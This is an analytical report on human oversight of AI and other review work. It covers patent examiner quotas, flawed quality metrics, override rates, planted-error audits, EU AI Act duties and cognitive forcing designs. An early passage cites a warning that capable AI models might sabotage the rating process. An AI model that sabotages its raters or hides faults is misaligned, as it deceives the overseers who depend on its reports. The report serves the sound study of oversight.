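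People checking the assistant have the same difficulties as before. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Those rates correspond to an ability of about 1.1 on the scale from the first section, close to that of the less able reviewer. The experts caught 55 percent of the errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29 percent when it was off by two.

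All of this assumes that the assistant is doing its best, which may not be true. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn to sabotage the rating process, and argue that people should not fully trust AI raters without better ways to monitor them. A reviewer who receives an empty list of faults can't tell from the list alone whether the answer is sound, the assistant missed something, or it didn't look hard enough.

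## Will the time AI saves go into better review or into more cases?

A reviewer who finishes part of a case sooner with an AI's help can spend the saved time on the rest of that case or on a new one. Employers largely decide which through the quotas they set. In October 2025, the US patent office made its AI search compulsory and raised examiners' quotas.

### What changed in October 2025

Examiners used to need 95 percent of their production goal to be rated "fully successful." They now need 100 percent, according to the 2025 USPTO presentation *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community*. An examiner who only just met the old standard must finish 5.3 percent more work in the same hours, which leaves about an hour less for a typical case. The top rating still requires 110 percent, so examiners who already aimed for it are less affected.

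Examiners at GS-15, the highest grade, lost more time per case. The office used to expect 1.35 times as much work from them as from a GS-12, and now expects 1.45 times as much. Together with the new standard, this means they must do 13 percent more work, which leaves 12 percent less time per case.

The office also cut some of the extra time it gives for particular tasks. Examiners used to get an hour for each interview with an applicant. They now get one hour of interview time per application, or per paid extra round, and need a supervisor's approval for more. An examiner who needs two conversations to understand a difficult invention may have to take the second hour from the time for the rest of the case.

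The office cut the credit examiners get for applications whose claims another country's patent office has already found allowable, from 2 counts to 1.5. These applications make up only about 1.8 percent of filings, but the same reasoning could apply to AI, since examiners need less time when part of the work is already done. That is sensible when the earlier work is good, but it also leaves examiners less time to notice when it isn't.

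Other changes favoured quality. Output and quality now each make up 40 percent of an examiner's appraisal, up from 30, while the weight given to meeting time limits for individual cases fell from 30 percent to 10. Supervisors must check at least four office actions per examiner in depth every quarter, up from two. They must also check the main claims in every first action by a senior examiner before the office sends it out.

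These checks could catch hurried mistakes, but supervisors need time for them too. A supervisor with 12 senior examiners who each finish four first actions a fortnight would have 48 to check. Checking each for half an hour would take 24 hours, or 30 percent of the supervisor's working time.

### A smaller backlog and longer waits

GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* reported in November 2026 that the backlog of applications waiting for a first decision had fallen from 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. The patent office wants the backlog below 599,000, as it last was in 2020. GAO thinks this is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

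The higher quotas may not have contributed much to the drop in the backlog. In testimony to Congress, Squires (2026) put the backlog at 788,229 at the end of September 2025, just before the higher quotas took effect. So it had fallen by about 50,000 in roughly eight months under the old quotas, and it fell by about 32,000 in the next eleven months. It might have fallen even less without the change, but there is no sign that the change sped up the decline.

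Meanwhile, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent. Part of this rise could be a statistical effect, because examiners have to take up their oldest case every two weeks, and finishing old cases raises the average wait among finished ones.

Some of the work may also have moved to later rounds, which the backlog figure doesn't include. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests for paid extra rounds have risen sharply, partly because of the office's progress with new applications. Hurried first actions could also increase these requests, because an applicant who receives a weak rejection has good reason to keep arguing.

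GAO's warning about quality comes from interviews with examiners, their union, former officials and others, who said that higher quotas and less training could make examination worse and keep driving examiners out. The union has an interest in lower quotas, and the warning is not based on a measured rise in errors. The promotion studies give a better reason to expect more errors, because they found that examiners with fewer hours per case granted more weak patents.

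GAO found that 2.9 percent of examiners left in fiscal year 2020 and 7.6 percent in fiscal year 2025. In a workforce of about 9,000, that is a rise from about 260 departures to 680. MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention* describes heavier workloads as a possible cause. The October 2025 quotas can't have started the rise, because it happened before they took effect. Attrition was still 7.6 percent in the year to August 2026, so the quotas may have helped to keep it high.

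The office has accepted that speed and quality can conflict. When GAO raised the same problem in April 2025, the office called balancing quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). It would presumably defend the new quotas by pointing to the extra checks by supervisors. But when its acting patents commissioner described the benefits of AI agents in October 2026, he stressed a shorter review process, Graham reported.

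### How much extra work uses up the saved time?

Suppose an examiner has 40 hours a week and handles two cases, spending 10 hours on each search and 10 on judgement, which here means comparing the documents with the claims, deciding and writing. An AI tool then halves the search time. What happens to judgement depends on the quota:

| Cases per week | Hours per case | Search | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
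| 2, without AI | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, with AI | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2.5, with AI | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 2.67, with AI | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3, with AI | 13.3 | 5 | 8.3 |

An examiner who spends 5 hours searching needs 15 hours per case to keep 10 hours for judgement. A 40-hour week then covers 2.67 cases, so raising the quota by one third, from two cases a week, uses up all the time saved. At three cases a week, the examiner has about 8.3 hours per case for judgement, less than before despite having better tools.

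If x is the share of the total time per case that the AI saves, the quota can rise by this much before judgement loses time:

q = x / (1 − x)

In the example, AI saves 25 percent of the time per case (x), so the quota could rise by 33 percent (q) before examiners had to spend less time on the rest of each case. Real examiners spend about 40 percent of their time searching, so halving search time would save about 20 percent of the total and allow a quota rise of about 25 percent.

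The October 2025 quota rise of 5.3 percent was much smaller than that. To make up for it, the AI tools had to save 5 percent of the time per case, which is about an eighth of the search time, or 29 percent of the search time for a GS-15 examiner. That seems achievable for a good tool, but in the office's 2023 surveys examiners said that its AI tools made their work take longer. If that is still true, the tools were already reducing the time examiners had for judgement before the quota rose.

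The formula also assumes that a faster search does not change how much judgement a case needs. A better tool may find more documents worth comparing with the claims. If it finds two more per case and each takes an hour to analyse, a case takes 17 hours instead of 15, and an 18 percent rise in the quota uses up the time saved. Examiners may also learn about an unfamiliar field by searching it, so some of the hours saved may have been useful preparation for the decision.

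There is a good argument for using some of the saved time on more cases. At 2.67 cases a week, each application gets as much judgement as before, and a third more applicants get an answer. If the extra cases come from a backlog the office must eventually clear, it makes the same total number of mistakes, only sooner. Above that rate, examiners decide faster by taking less care. The office can't know what the rate is without measuring how much time the tools save, and it had published no such measurement when it raised the quota.

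### When the workload keeps growing

A one-off saving does not last if more work arrives every year. Naito's model of review capacity starts from a simple condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a given period, L is the hours a proper review of each case takes, and C is the total hours reviewers have in that period. A team with 1,000 hours a month can properly review 50 cases at 20 hours each. If 80 arrive, the team can leave 30 unreviewed, give every case 12.5 hours, or do something in between.

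Naito assumes that the workload, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a roughly constant number of hours. Compound growth eventually overtakes constant additions, however large they are. If g is the yearly growth of the workload, multiplying capacity once by a factor k buys this many years:

ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

At 30 percent growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. The AI tool in the example cuts the time per case from 20 hours to 15, which has the same effect as a third more reviewers and buys 1.1 years. The growth rate matters far more than the size of the improvement:

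| Yearly growth of workload | Years bought by cutting 20 hours to 15 | Years bought by doubling reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.5 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

In the model, a proper review takes a fixed number of hours, so a review either meets the standard or fails it. Patent examiners' grant rates rose step by step as their hours shrank, which suggests that quality declines gradually and starts to decline before a team is formally over capacity.

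### How fast are submissions growing?

New US patent filings rose by only 2 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to Squires. At that rate, a good search tool could relieve examiners for over a decade. But the figure predates the strongest current AI systems, and the surge in Japanese filings in December 2025 shows that volume can change within a month.

Submissions of scientific papers have grown much faster. The preprint server arXiv hosts papers that have not yet passed peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10 percent a year until 2024 and about 40 percent a year after that. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators,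 more than one for every five submissions.

In 2025 the server limited review articles and position papers in computer science, explaining that generative AI had made them "fast and easy to write," as quoted by 404 Media. In October 2026 it limited each author to two new submissions a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server still received 42,000 papers that month. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by less than 1 percent, but one month is too short to tell whether the limit is working.

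If growth comes from many people writing slightly more, a limit of two papers a month, aimed at the most prolific authors, will barely slow it. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found growth in 29 of 30 branches of mathematics. The share of active mathematics authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45 to 3.80 percent, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21 to 0.49 percent. The limit would not affect most of these authors, because it allows 24 papers a year.

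AI is probably part of the cause. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing with similar authors whose abstracts did not. The AI users' output rose 36 percent more on arXiv, and 53 and 60 percent more on two other preprint servers. Some researchers may have turned to AI because they were about to write more anyway. The detection method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, and the data end in June 2024.

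Naito cites the study's range across groups of authors, 23.7 to 89.3 percent, as evidence of rising volume. These are one-time increases for each author who adopts AI. Naito converts them into yearly growth of 10 to 27 percent by assuming that adoption spreads over a few years. The 30 percent in the best-known example is therefore an illustration, too high for US patents so far and too low for recent preprints, most of which get a less thorough review than a patent application.

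The hours needed per item could also grow. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. A reviewer who once used polished writing as a quick sign of careful work now has to check the substance. That would take longer, but nobody has measured how much longer, and there is no direct evidence for Naito's assumption that hours per item grow by 10 to 40 percent a year.

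### Could reviewers' capacity grow just as fast?

The strongest objection to Naito's model is that AI also helps reviewers, and may help them more every year. If capacity grows at a compound rate h, a team that starts with s times the capacity it needs runs out after:

ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] years

A team with twice the capacity it needs and a workload growing by 30 percent a year will run out of spare capacity in 2.6 years if its capacity stays fixed, and in 8.7 years if its capacity grows by 20 percent a year. It will never run out if its capacity grows by 30 percent or more a year.

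Naito includes this case but considers it unrealistic for human reviewers, because AI help raises their output by a limited factor and someone must still verify what the AI has checked. In the 20-hour example, an AI that did the entire search would double capacity once. Further increases would require the AI to take over judgement too. If it cut the remaining 10 hours by a fifth every year, capacity would grow by 25 percent a year, but after ten years the examiner would spend about one hour on each case. Capacity can therefore keep up with demand for a long time if the organisation lets the AI do more and more of the reviewing.

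That may be acceptable if the AI reviews well. Naito's reply that every AI check needs a further check overstates the difficulty, because an organisation can test an AI checker on a sample. It needs about 600 faultless cases to be 95 percent confident that the checker's error rate is below 0.5 percent, whether the checker handles 10,000 cases or a million. However, the sample shows how often the checker fails without finding the individual failures, which still increase with volume. The organisation also has to test again whenever the model or the submissions change.

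### Limiting what reviewers receive

Since added capacity only delays the problem in his model, Naito proposes slowing the inflow of submissions. An institution would fix the total hours its reviewers spend and limit how many items each verified person may submit. It would also score submissions by features that anyone can count, such as claims, pages and cited documents. People who exceeded the limits would have to spend hours waiting at an office for each extra submission, a wait that AI can't shorten.

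The fixed hours are the most useful part because they let managers and applicants see the overload. When too much work arrives, the queue gets longer and each review stays as thorough as before. If a quota rises with demand, reviews get shorter instead, and the damage is much harder to see.

The waiting requirement would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office, and Naito presents it only to show that such a system is possible. Legal obstacles are also serious. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that limited applicants to 25 claims unless they met further conditions, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. Applicants also adapted when the European office began charging more for extra claims, filing fewer claims but keeping the breadth of their protection.

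In Naito's simulations, teams that rely only on hiring and training exceed their capacity after a median of five years, and the full set of limits extends this to eight. The advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to evade the scoring within about six years. Even with the limits, reviewers can't handle half of the work that arrives in the tenth year. These results depend on assumed growth rates, so they are better evidence about which measures last than about when any real office will be overwhelmed.

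### More code than people can read

Naito's model leaves out work that a mechanical check can prove correct. Writing software is partly this kind of work, because a computer can test every change to a program without using a reviewer's time.

Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for review and spends 50 minutes on each change, about as long as the contractors in OpenAI's CriticGPT study took. The engineer can review 12 changes a week. If an AI triples the number of changes to 36, each gets less than 17 minutes. If automatic tests reject a third of them first, 24 remain and each gets 25 minutes. The tests would have to reject two thirds of the changes to restore the original 50 minutes.

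The faults that remain are also likely to be harder to find, because automatic tests catch only what someone thought to test for. They relieve reviewers most when the faults they miss do little harm.

Many users of Anthropic's coding agent no longer approve every command but still reject many of its plans for whole tasks, so they may be reserving their attention for the decisions that affect the most code. We don't know whether they spend the time they save reading the finished code or starting another task.

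## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

A manager who raises quotas or brings in an AI tool can count the extra cases straight away, but missed errors go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. At the US patent office, supervisors check some of each examiner's work, and a separate quality office checks a random sample of all examiners' work. Auditors found serious weaknesses in both systems.

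### How to fail every check and still pass

Until October 2025, supervisors had to review at least two of each examiner's office actions per quarter, or eight a year. The office then took the number of reviews that found a clear error and divided it by all the office actions the examiner had issued that year, including those nobody had checked. GAO calculated the result for an examiner who issues 140 actions, about the yearly average, and makes a clear error in all eight that the supervisor reviews:

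8 / 140 = 5.7%

The limit for a "fully successful" quality rating was 6.49 percent, so this examiner passes. Dividing by the eight reviewed actions would have given an error rate of 100 percent. To fail an examiner with this output, a supervisor would have to find errors in ten reviews, and fewer than a fifth of examiners had that many reviews in a year. The office has since doubled the minimum number of reviews to 16 a year. If it kept the same formula and limit, an examiner can still pass with clear errors in nine of the 16.

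Supervisors could also choose which actions to review. One examiner told GAO that their supervisor let examiners pick the actions, so the examiner took particular care over the ones they planned to hand in. A supervisor who found a clear error could coach the examiner and leave the error out of the score. Officials said they usually did this the first time or two, because counting every error against examiners can discourage them more than it helps. That may be good teaching, but the score then understates how often the examiner is wrong.

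About 84 percent of examiners received one of the two ratings above "fully successful" for quality in fiscal year 2023. The Commerce Department's guidance reserves the top rating for "rare, high-quality performance".

Even with a better formula, eight reviews would be too few to judge one examiner. An examiner who makes a clear error in 16 percent of actions has a one-in-four chance of having no clear errors in the eight actions reviewed.

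The quality office's random sample covers about 12,000 office actions a year, or 1 percent of the total. That is enough to estimate a rate for the whole office, but it is only one or two actions per examiner. In fiscal year 2023, between 92 and 98 percent of actions complied with each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84 percent complied with all four. The combined rate is lower because different actions fail different requirements. Suppose that out of 100 actions, 8 fail only on obviousness, 4 only on the description, 2 only on novelty and 2 only on subject matter. At least 92 actions then meet each requirement, but 16 of the 100 are faulty. The patent office set goals for the separate rates and reported them to Congress, but it had no goal for the combined rate.

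The office agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said it would reconsider how supervisors choose actions and when an error should count towards a rating, and it accepted that the combined rate is meaningful. One official partly defended the existing goals, saying that applicants' feedback showed diminishing benefits from pursuing perfect compliance. GAO lists all eight as open, meaning it has not confirmed what the office has done about them.

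### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect about people who check AI output is the override rate, the share of outputs they change or reject. A rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping, and a higher one looks like real oversight. But the rate depends on three things at once:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the reviewers' detection rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Suppose two teams each check 1,000 outputs and wrongly change 1 percent of the correct ones:

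| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 20 |
| Correct outputs changed | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Errors missed | 2 | 80 |

The two teams have almost identical override rates, but team B misses 40 times as many errors. Its reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors, but their AI makes so many more that they still find about as many as team A's reviewers. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

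*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on AI systems that only appear to be under human control, recommends examining the quality of overrides. This would expose a team that mostly changes correct outputs, but it would not distinguish team A from team B, because about 65 percent of team A's overrides correct a real error, compared with 69 percent of team B's. The teams differ in how many errors they approved. Someone who thoroughly rechecked 100 approved outputs from each team would expect to find about eight errors from team B and probably none from team A.

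Setting a minimum override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

### Checking a random sample again

Rechecking a random sample of decisions can reveal both misses and false alarms, provided that the sample includes approvals and the second reviewer doesn't know the first decision. At the patent office, nobody had to recheck an office action after a quality reviewer reported no legal fault in it, which happened about 82 percent of the time, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent...* (2025). If the reviewer did report a fault, at least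 three other people looked at the finding, and the examiner's department could dispute it.

The quality office also had a procedure for auditing unusually strict or lenient reviewers, which selected those whose rate of reported faults was more than three standard deviations from the average. For lenient reviewers, this put the cutoff below zero, so the rule could never select one. On obviousness, for example, reviewers found fault with about 11 percent of actions on average, so the cutoff is negative whenever the standard deviation exceeds 3.7 points.

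One reviewer reported obviousness faults in only 3 of 231 actions, compared with about 25 expected at the average rate. Those actions may have come from a field where examiners make fewer mistakes, but the quality office never audited the reviewer's work to find out. The inspector general warned that light scrutiny could make such reviewers more lenient, deliberately or not.

GAO found a similar imbalance when managers reopened completed reviews. Between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, managers changed 41 outcomes, 39 of them from faulty to compliant. These changes were too few to affect the published rates much, since the quality office completed more than 40,000 reviews in that time. But the office's policy generally prevented managers from adding a fault that the reviewer had missed, and their bonuses depended partly on the results.

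Measuring errors also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. The inspector general followed up on 65 office actions in which the quality office had found an error, all on applications that built on earlier ones. Supervisors had not corrected the error in 23 of these actions, and the office had no evidence of coaching for 51. The departments said some errors no longer needed correcting because applicants had since changed or cancelled the claims.

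Even a well-designed recheck will miss some faults. If 10 percent of approved outputs are faulty and the second reviewer catches 80 percent of the faulty ones, the organisation will think only 8 percent are faulty. Rechecking also takes a lot of work when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, someone would have to search 10,000 outputs to learn how reviewers had handled 50 errors.

### Giving two reviewers the same case

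In parallel examination, two people decide the same case without seeing each other's answers. If each case has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Two reviewers who disagree on 20 of 100 cases have therefore made at least 20 mistakes between them. Agreement is less informative, because both may have missed the same fault.

If the reviewers also list the faults they find, the overlap gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose Ana finds 30 faults, Ben finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Ana found 18 of Ben's 24, which suggests that she detects about 75 percent of faults. If her 30 are 75 percent of the total, the total is about 40:

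30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different faults, so about four remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The estimate assumes that Ana is no more likely to find a fault that Ben found than one he missed. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone and others to nobody. If there were ten more faults that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total would be 50, but the calculation would still give 40. The estimate would also be too low if Ana and Ben used the same AI assistant and mostly found the faults it flagged.

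The comparison of US patents with European and Japanese decisions worked in a similar way, although each office applies its own law. An employer can avoid that problem by having two of its own reviewers judge the same case. Doing this for a random 5 percent of cases would add only 5 percent to the work.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant errors among the cases its reviewers check and count how many they catch. Because it already knows the right answers, it can calculate a detection rate without searching thousands of cases. Airport security has long used this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners then find out whether they noticed them. Anthropic similarly planted dangerous commands among its coding agent's permission requests.

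The method can also measure individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

This figure is only useful if the planted errors are about as common and as hard to see as real ones. The breast screening study found that people miss far fewer faults when faults are common, so an employer that plants an error in every fifth case will probably overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. The planted errors also need to include rare kinds, because players of the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items. An airport that planted only common weapons would learn little about how well its screeners detect unusual ones.

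Planted errors may also be too easy to catch. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 AI models check code that describes computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real errors, which other AI models had made while writing the code. On the same chip designs, they missed only 9 of 504 artificial errors, each made by one small change. Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol stands out, while a real error sits within code that an AI generated to look right. The gap may be larger or smaller for human reviewers, but the explanation could easily apply to them. Employers could reduce the problem by planting real errors that someone caught earlier.

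A planted-error test should also require reviewers to say what is wrong. One model in Mahmud's study rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but correctly identified the fault in only 41 percent. It also rejected 41 percent of the correct designs, so it was bound to reject some faulty ones for the wrong reasons. The answer key also needs checking. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs had no real fault, and these six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

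The mix of errors in a test also affects the measured detection rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI systems on research papers with 100 planted errors, spread the errors evenly across categories and acknowledged that real ones may be distributed differently. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of arithmetic mistakes but only 20 percent of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 55 percent. If four in five real errors are omissions and the rest are arithmetic mistakes, the reviewer actually catches 34 percent.

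### Waiting for later outcomes

Some missed errors eventually surface on their own, for example when a court invalidates a patent or a program crashes. These errors are real and have consequences, but they are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers miss.

Court rulings on challenged patents, which critics of the patent office often cite, can't by themselves show how many patents are invalid overall. At the office's own appeal board, about a third of the patents in challenges that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims, but fewer than 1 percent of all patents face such a challenge. If exactly 1 percent did and a third of those failed, the board would have shown that 0.33 percent of all patents were at least partly invalid. We couldn't tell from its decisions alone whether the other 99 percent were valid.

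Weak patents are probably over-represented among those challenged, and settlements distort the figures further. If both sides can see whether a patent is valid, they have little reason to pay for a trial, so the cases that reach a decision tend to be close. The share of patents that courts invalidate could therefore stay much the same even if examiners improved.

Challengers also have far more time to search than examiners do. If a team of lawyers finds a document after hundreds of hours, that doesn't show that an examiner who missed it in 20 hours was careless. And court decisions that invalidate patents reveal only wrong approvals, because wrong refusals come to light only if the applicant appeals, as Oetiker did.

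Later outcomes are more useful for learning why reviewers miss errors. According to GAO, the patent office studied challenges at its appeal board and found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the prior art the challenger used. Unfamiliar technology and terminology probably kept examiners from finding it. This suggests that the main weakness in those cases was the search rather than a reluctance to reject, so stricter instructions would not have helped much.

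For AI output, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review or once the product was in use. They would also record its severity and how much AI helped with the review. If reviewers caught 80 defects and users later found 20 more, the detection rate was at most 80 percent, because some defects may still be undiscovered.

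### Timing the reviewers

Employers can easily record how long a review takes, but a shorter review may be either sensible or careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If q is the AI's error rate, the reviewer who wastes the least time overall, including time spent dealing with missed errors later, checks for:

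V = κ × ln(q / q₀)

where q₀ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and a missed one costs 600 minutes later, so q₀ is about 0.85 percent. The formula gives these results:

| Situation | Minutes spent checking | Errors caught | Outputs still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 10% of the time | 12.3 | 92% | 0.8% |
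| AI wrong 2% of the time | 4.3 | 58% | 0.8% |
| AI wrong 10% of the time, reviewer believes 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 4.2% |

An employer can't tell from review time alone whether reviewers still catch errors. A drop from 12 minutes to 4.3 is the right response if the AI has improved enough to justify it, but if it hasn't, five times as many errors get through.

Lijo tested how a mistaken belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer looked up no figures in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the 40. When the instructions gave the true rate, it let none through. Across all versions of the test, whenever the reviewer missed an error, it had not opened a source line that would have exposed it. A record of which sources a reviewer opened may therefore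 be more useful than a record of how long the review took. But the test used only one AI model, and a person can open a document without reading it.

Very short review times can be a sign of rubber-stamping, as the reported 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna suggests. Long review times don't prove careful checking, because the reviewer may have spent much of that time on something else.

### What European law requires

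The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to as late as 2 December 2027.

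In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that providers will treat the awareness rule as a duty to print a warning. They argue that a warning would not be enough, because the same article of the Act requires oversight to be effective. Experiments on AI advice support their argument, since even physicians who had completed a course on AI diagnosed less well when the AI's advice was wrong.

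Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 puts the duty on providers, who are the wrong party or at least only one of the two that should bear it. Providers control the system's design, but the organisation that uses it controls reviewers' workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation to appoint competent, trained people with enough authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold both parties responsible.

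Proving a violation would be difficult because people also make mistakes without AI, so a single wrong approval doesn't show that the reviewer deferred to it. Recreating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal only the most extreme cases. An organisation that regularly planted errors for reviewers to find would have much better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive tests for every high-risk system.

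Planting errors also requires agreement about what counts as an error. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent the provider set as its fairness standard. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might disagree with both. Someone has to decide who is right before anyone can say whether a reviewer who approved the selection was biased towards the AI.

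In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green made a broader case against relying on human oversight. He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He wrote that requiring oversight anyway gives a false sense of security and lets governments adopt faulty algorithms while the reviewer takes the blame. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI to avoid human mistakes, then ask the same people to catch the AI's mistakes.

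Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping if it covers every kind of review, because the law students who checked debt cases with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes. But his proposed remedy does not depend on that claim. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to give evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before starting. To meet that standard, an agency would have to show how many of the algorithm's errors its reviewers catch, not just that a person signs off every decision.

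## Which designs keep a reviewer's judgement independent of the AI?

If reviewers miss too many AI errors, an organisation can change when they see the AI's answer, add a second reviewer, or send each reviewer fewer cases. Most of these designs aim for a judgement that the AI has not influenced. They differ greatly in how much time they take, and almost all of them can fail when reviewers have to meet a quota.

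### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In the simplest design, reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, as when a doctor writes down a diagnosis before opening the AI's. This is harder when reviewers are checking something the AI wrote, such as a report, because they have to read it to judge it. But they can still work out the key figures from the source documents before opening the report, or judge the whole report before opening an AI assistant's list of possible faults.

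*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, received it together with the clinical information, or received none. Those who diagnosed first did best, and those without AI did worst. Physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice at the start, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers, who had the physicians think aloud, attribute the advantage to a more thorough reading of the clinical information.

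If reviewers respond as these physicians did, the design should reduce both misses and false alarms. But people can still give up a right answer. Participants in the face-matching experiment always answered first, yet they often abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong verdict. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells also judged every image without AI first, but Rosbach and colleagues found that they then moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse.

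If an organisation keeps reviewers' first answers on file, it can tell when a reviewer initially disagreed with the AI but changed their mind after seeing its answer. A colleague can then look at the case again.

The main drawback of requiring a judgement before the reviewer sees the AI's answer is that the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided, so the AI saves no time on that case. Under a quota, a reviewer can avoid the extra work by entering "no fault found" every time and waiting for the AI's answer. Seeded errors would expose this habit, because the reviewer would catch them only after seeing that answer. An employer that doesn't have time for a full first judgement on every case could require one on a random tenth of cases.

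### Delays and prompts that force thought

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people before they can accept an answer without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested an answer but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds.

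| Help | Right ingredient found, all meals | Right ingredient found, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with forced thought | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled their share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI did even better. Across all the meals, it made no significant difference. The figures imply that people who were forced to think did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The design is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

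The three features did about equally well, so a delay alone may work as well as asking people to decide first. But each group was small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the features.

Asking staff which software they like may be a poor way for employers to choose it. In this experiment, the more people said they would like to use a system, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forcing features, and that the people who benefited most already enjoyed hard thinking. It also quotes a researcher who thinks people abandon such systems in routine work but may put up with them in medicine or law.

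Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an AI's explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. In two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), full explanations reduced it more, which casts doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from making people work out the rest.

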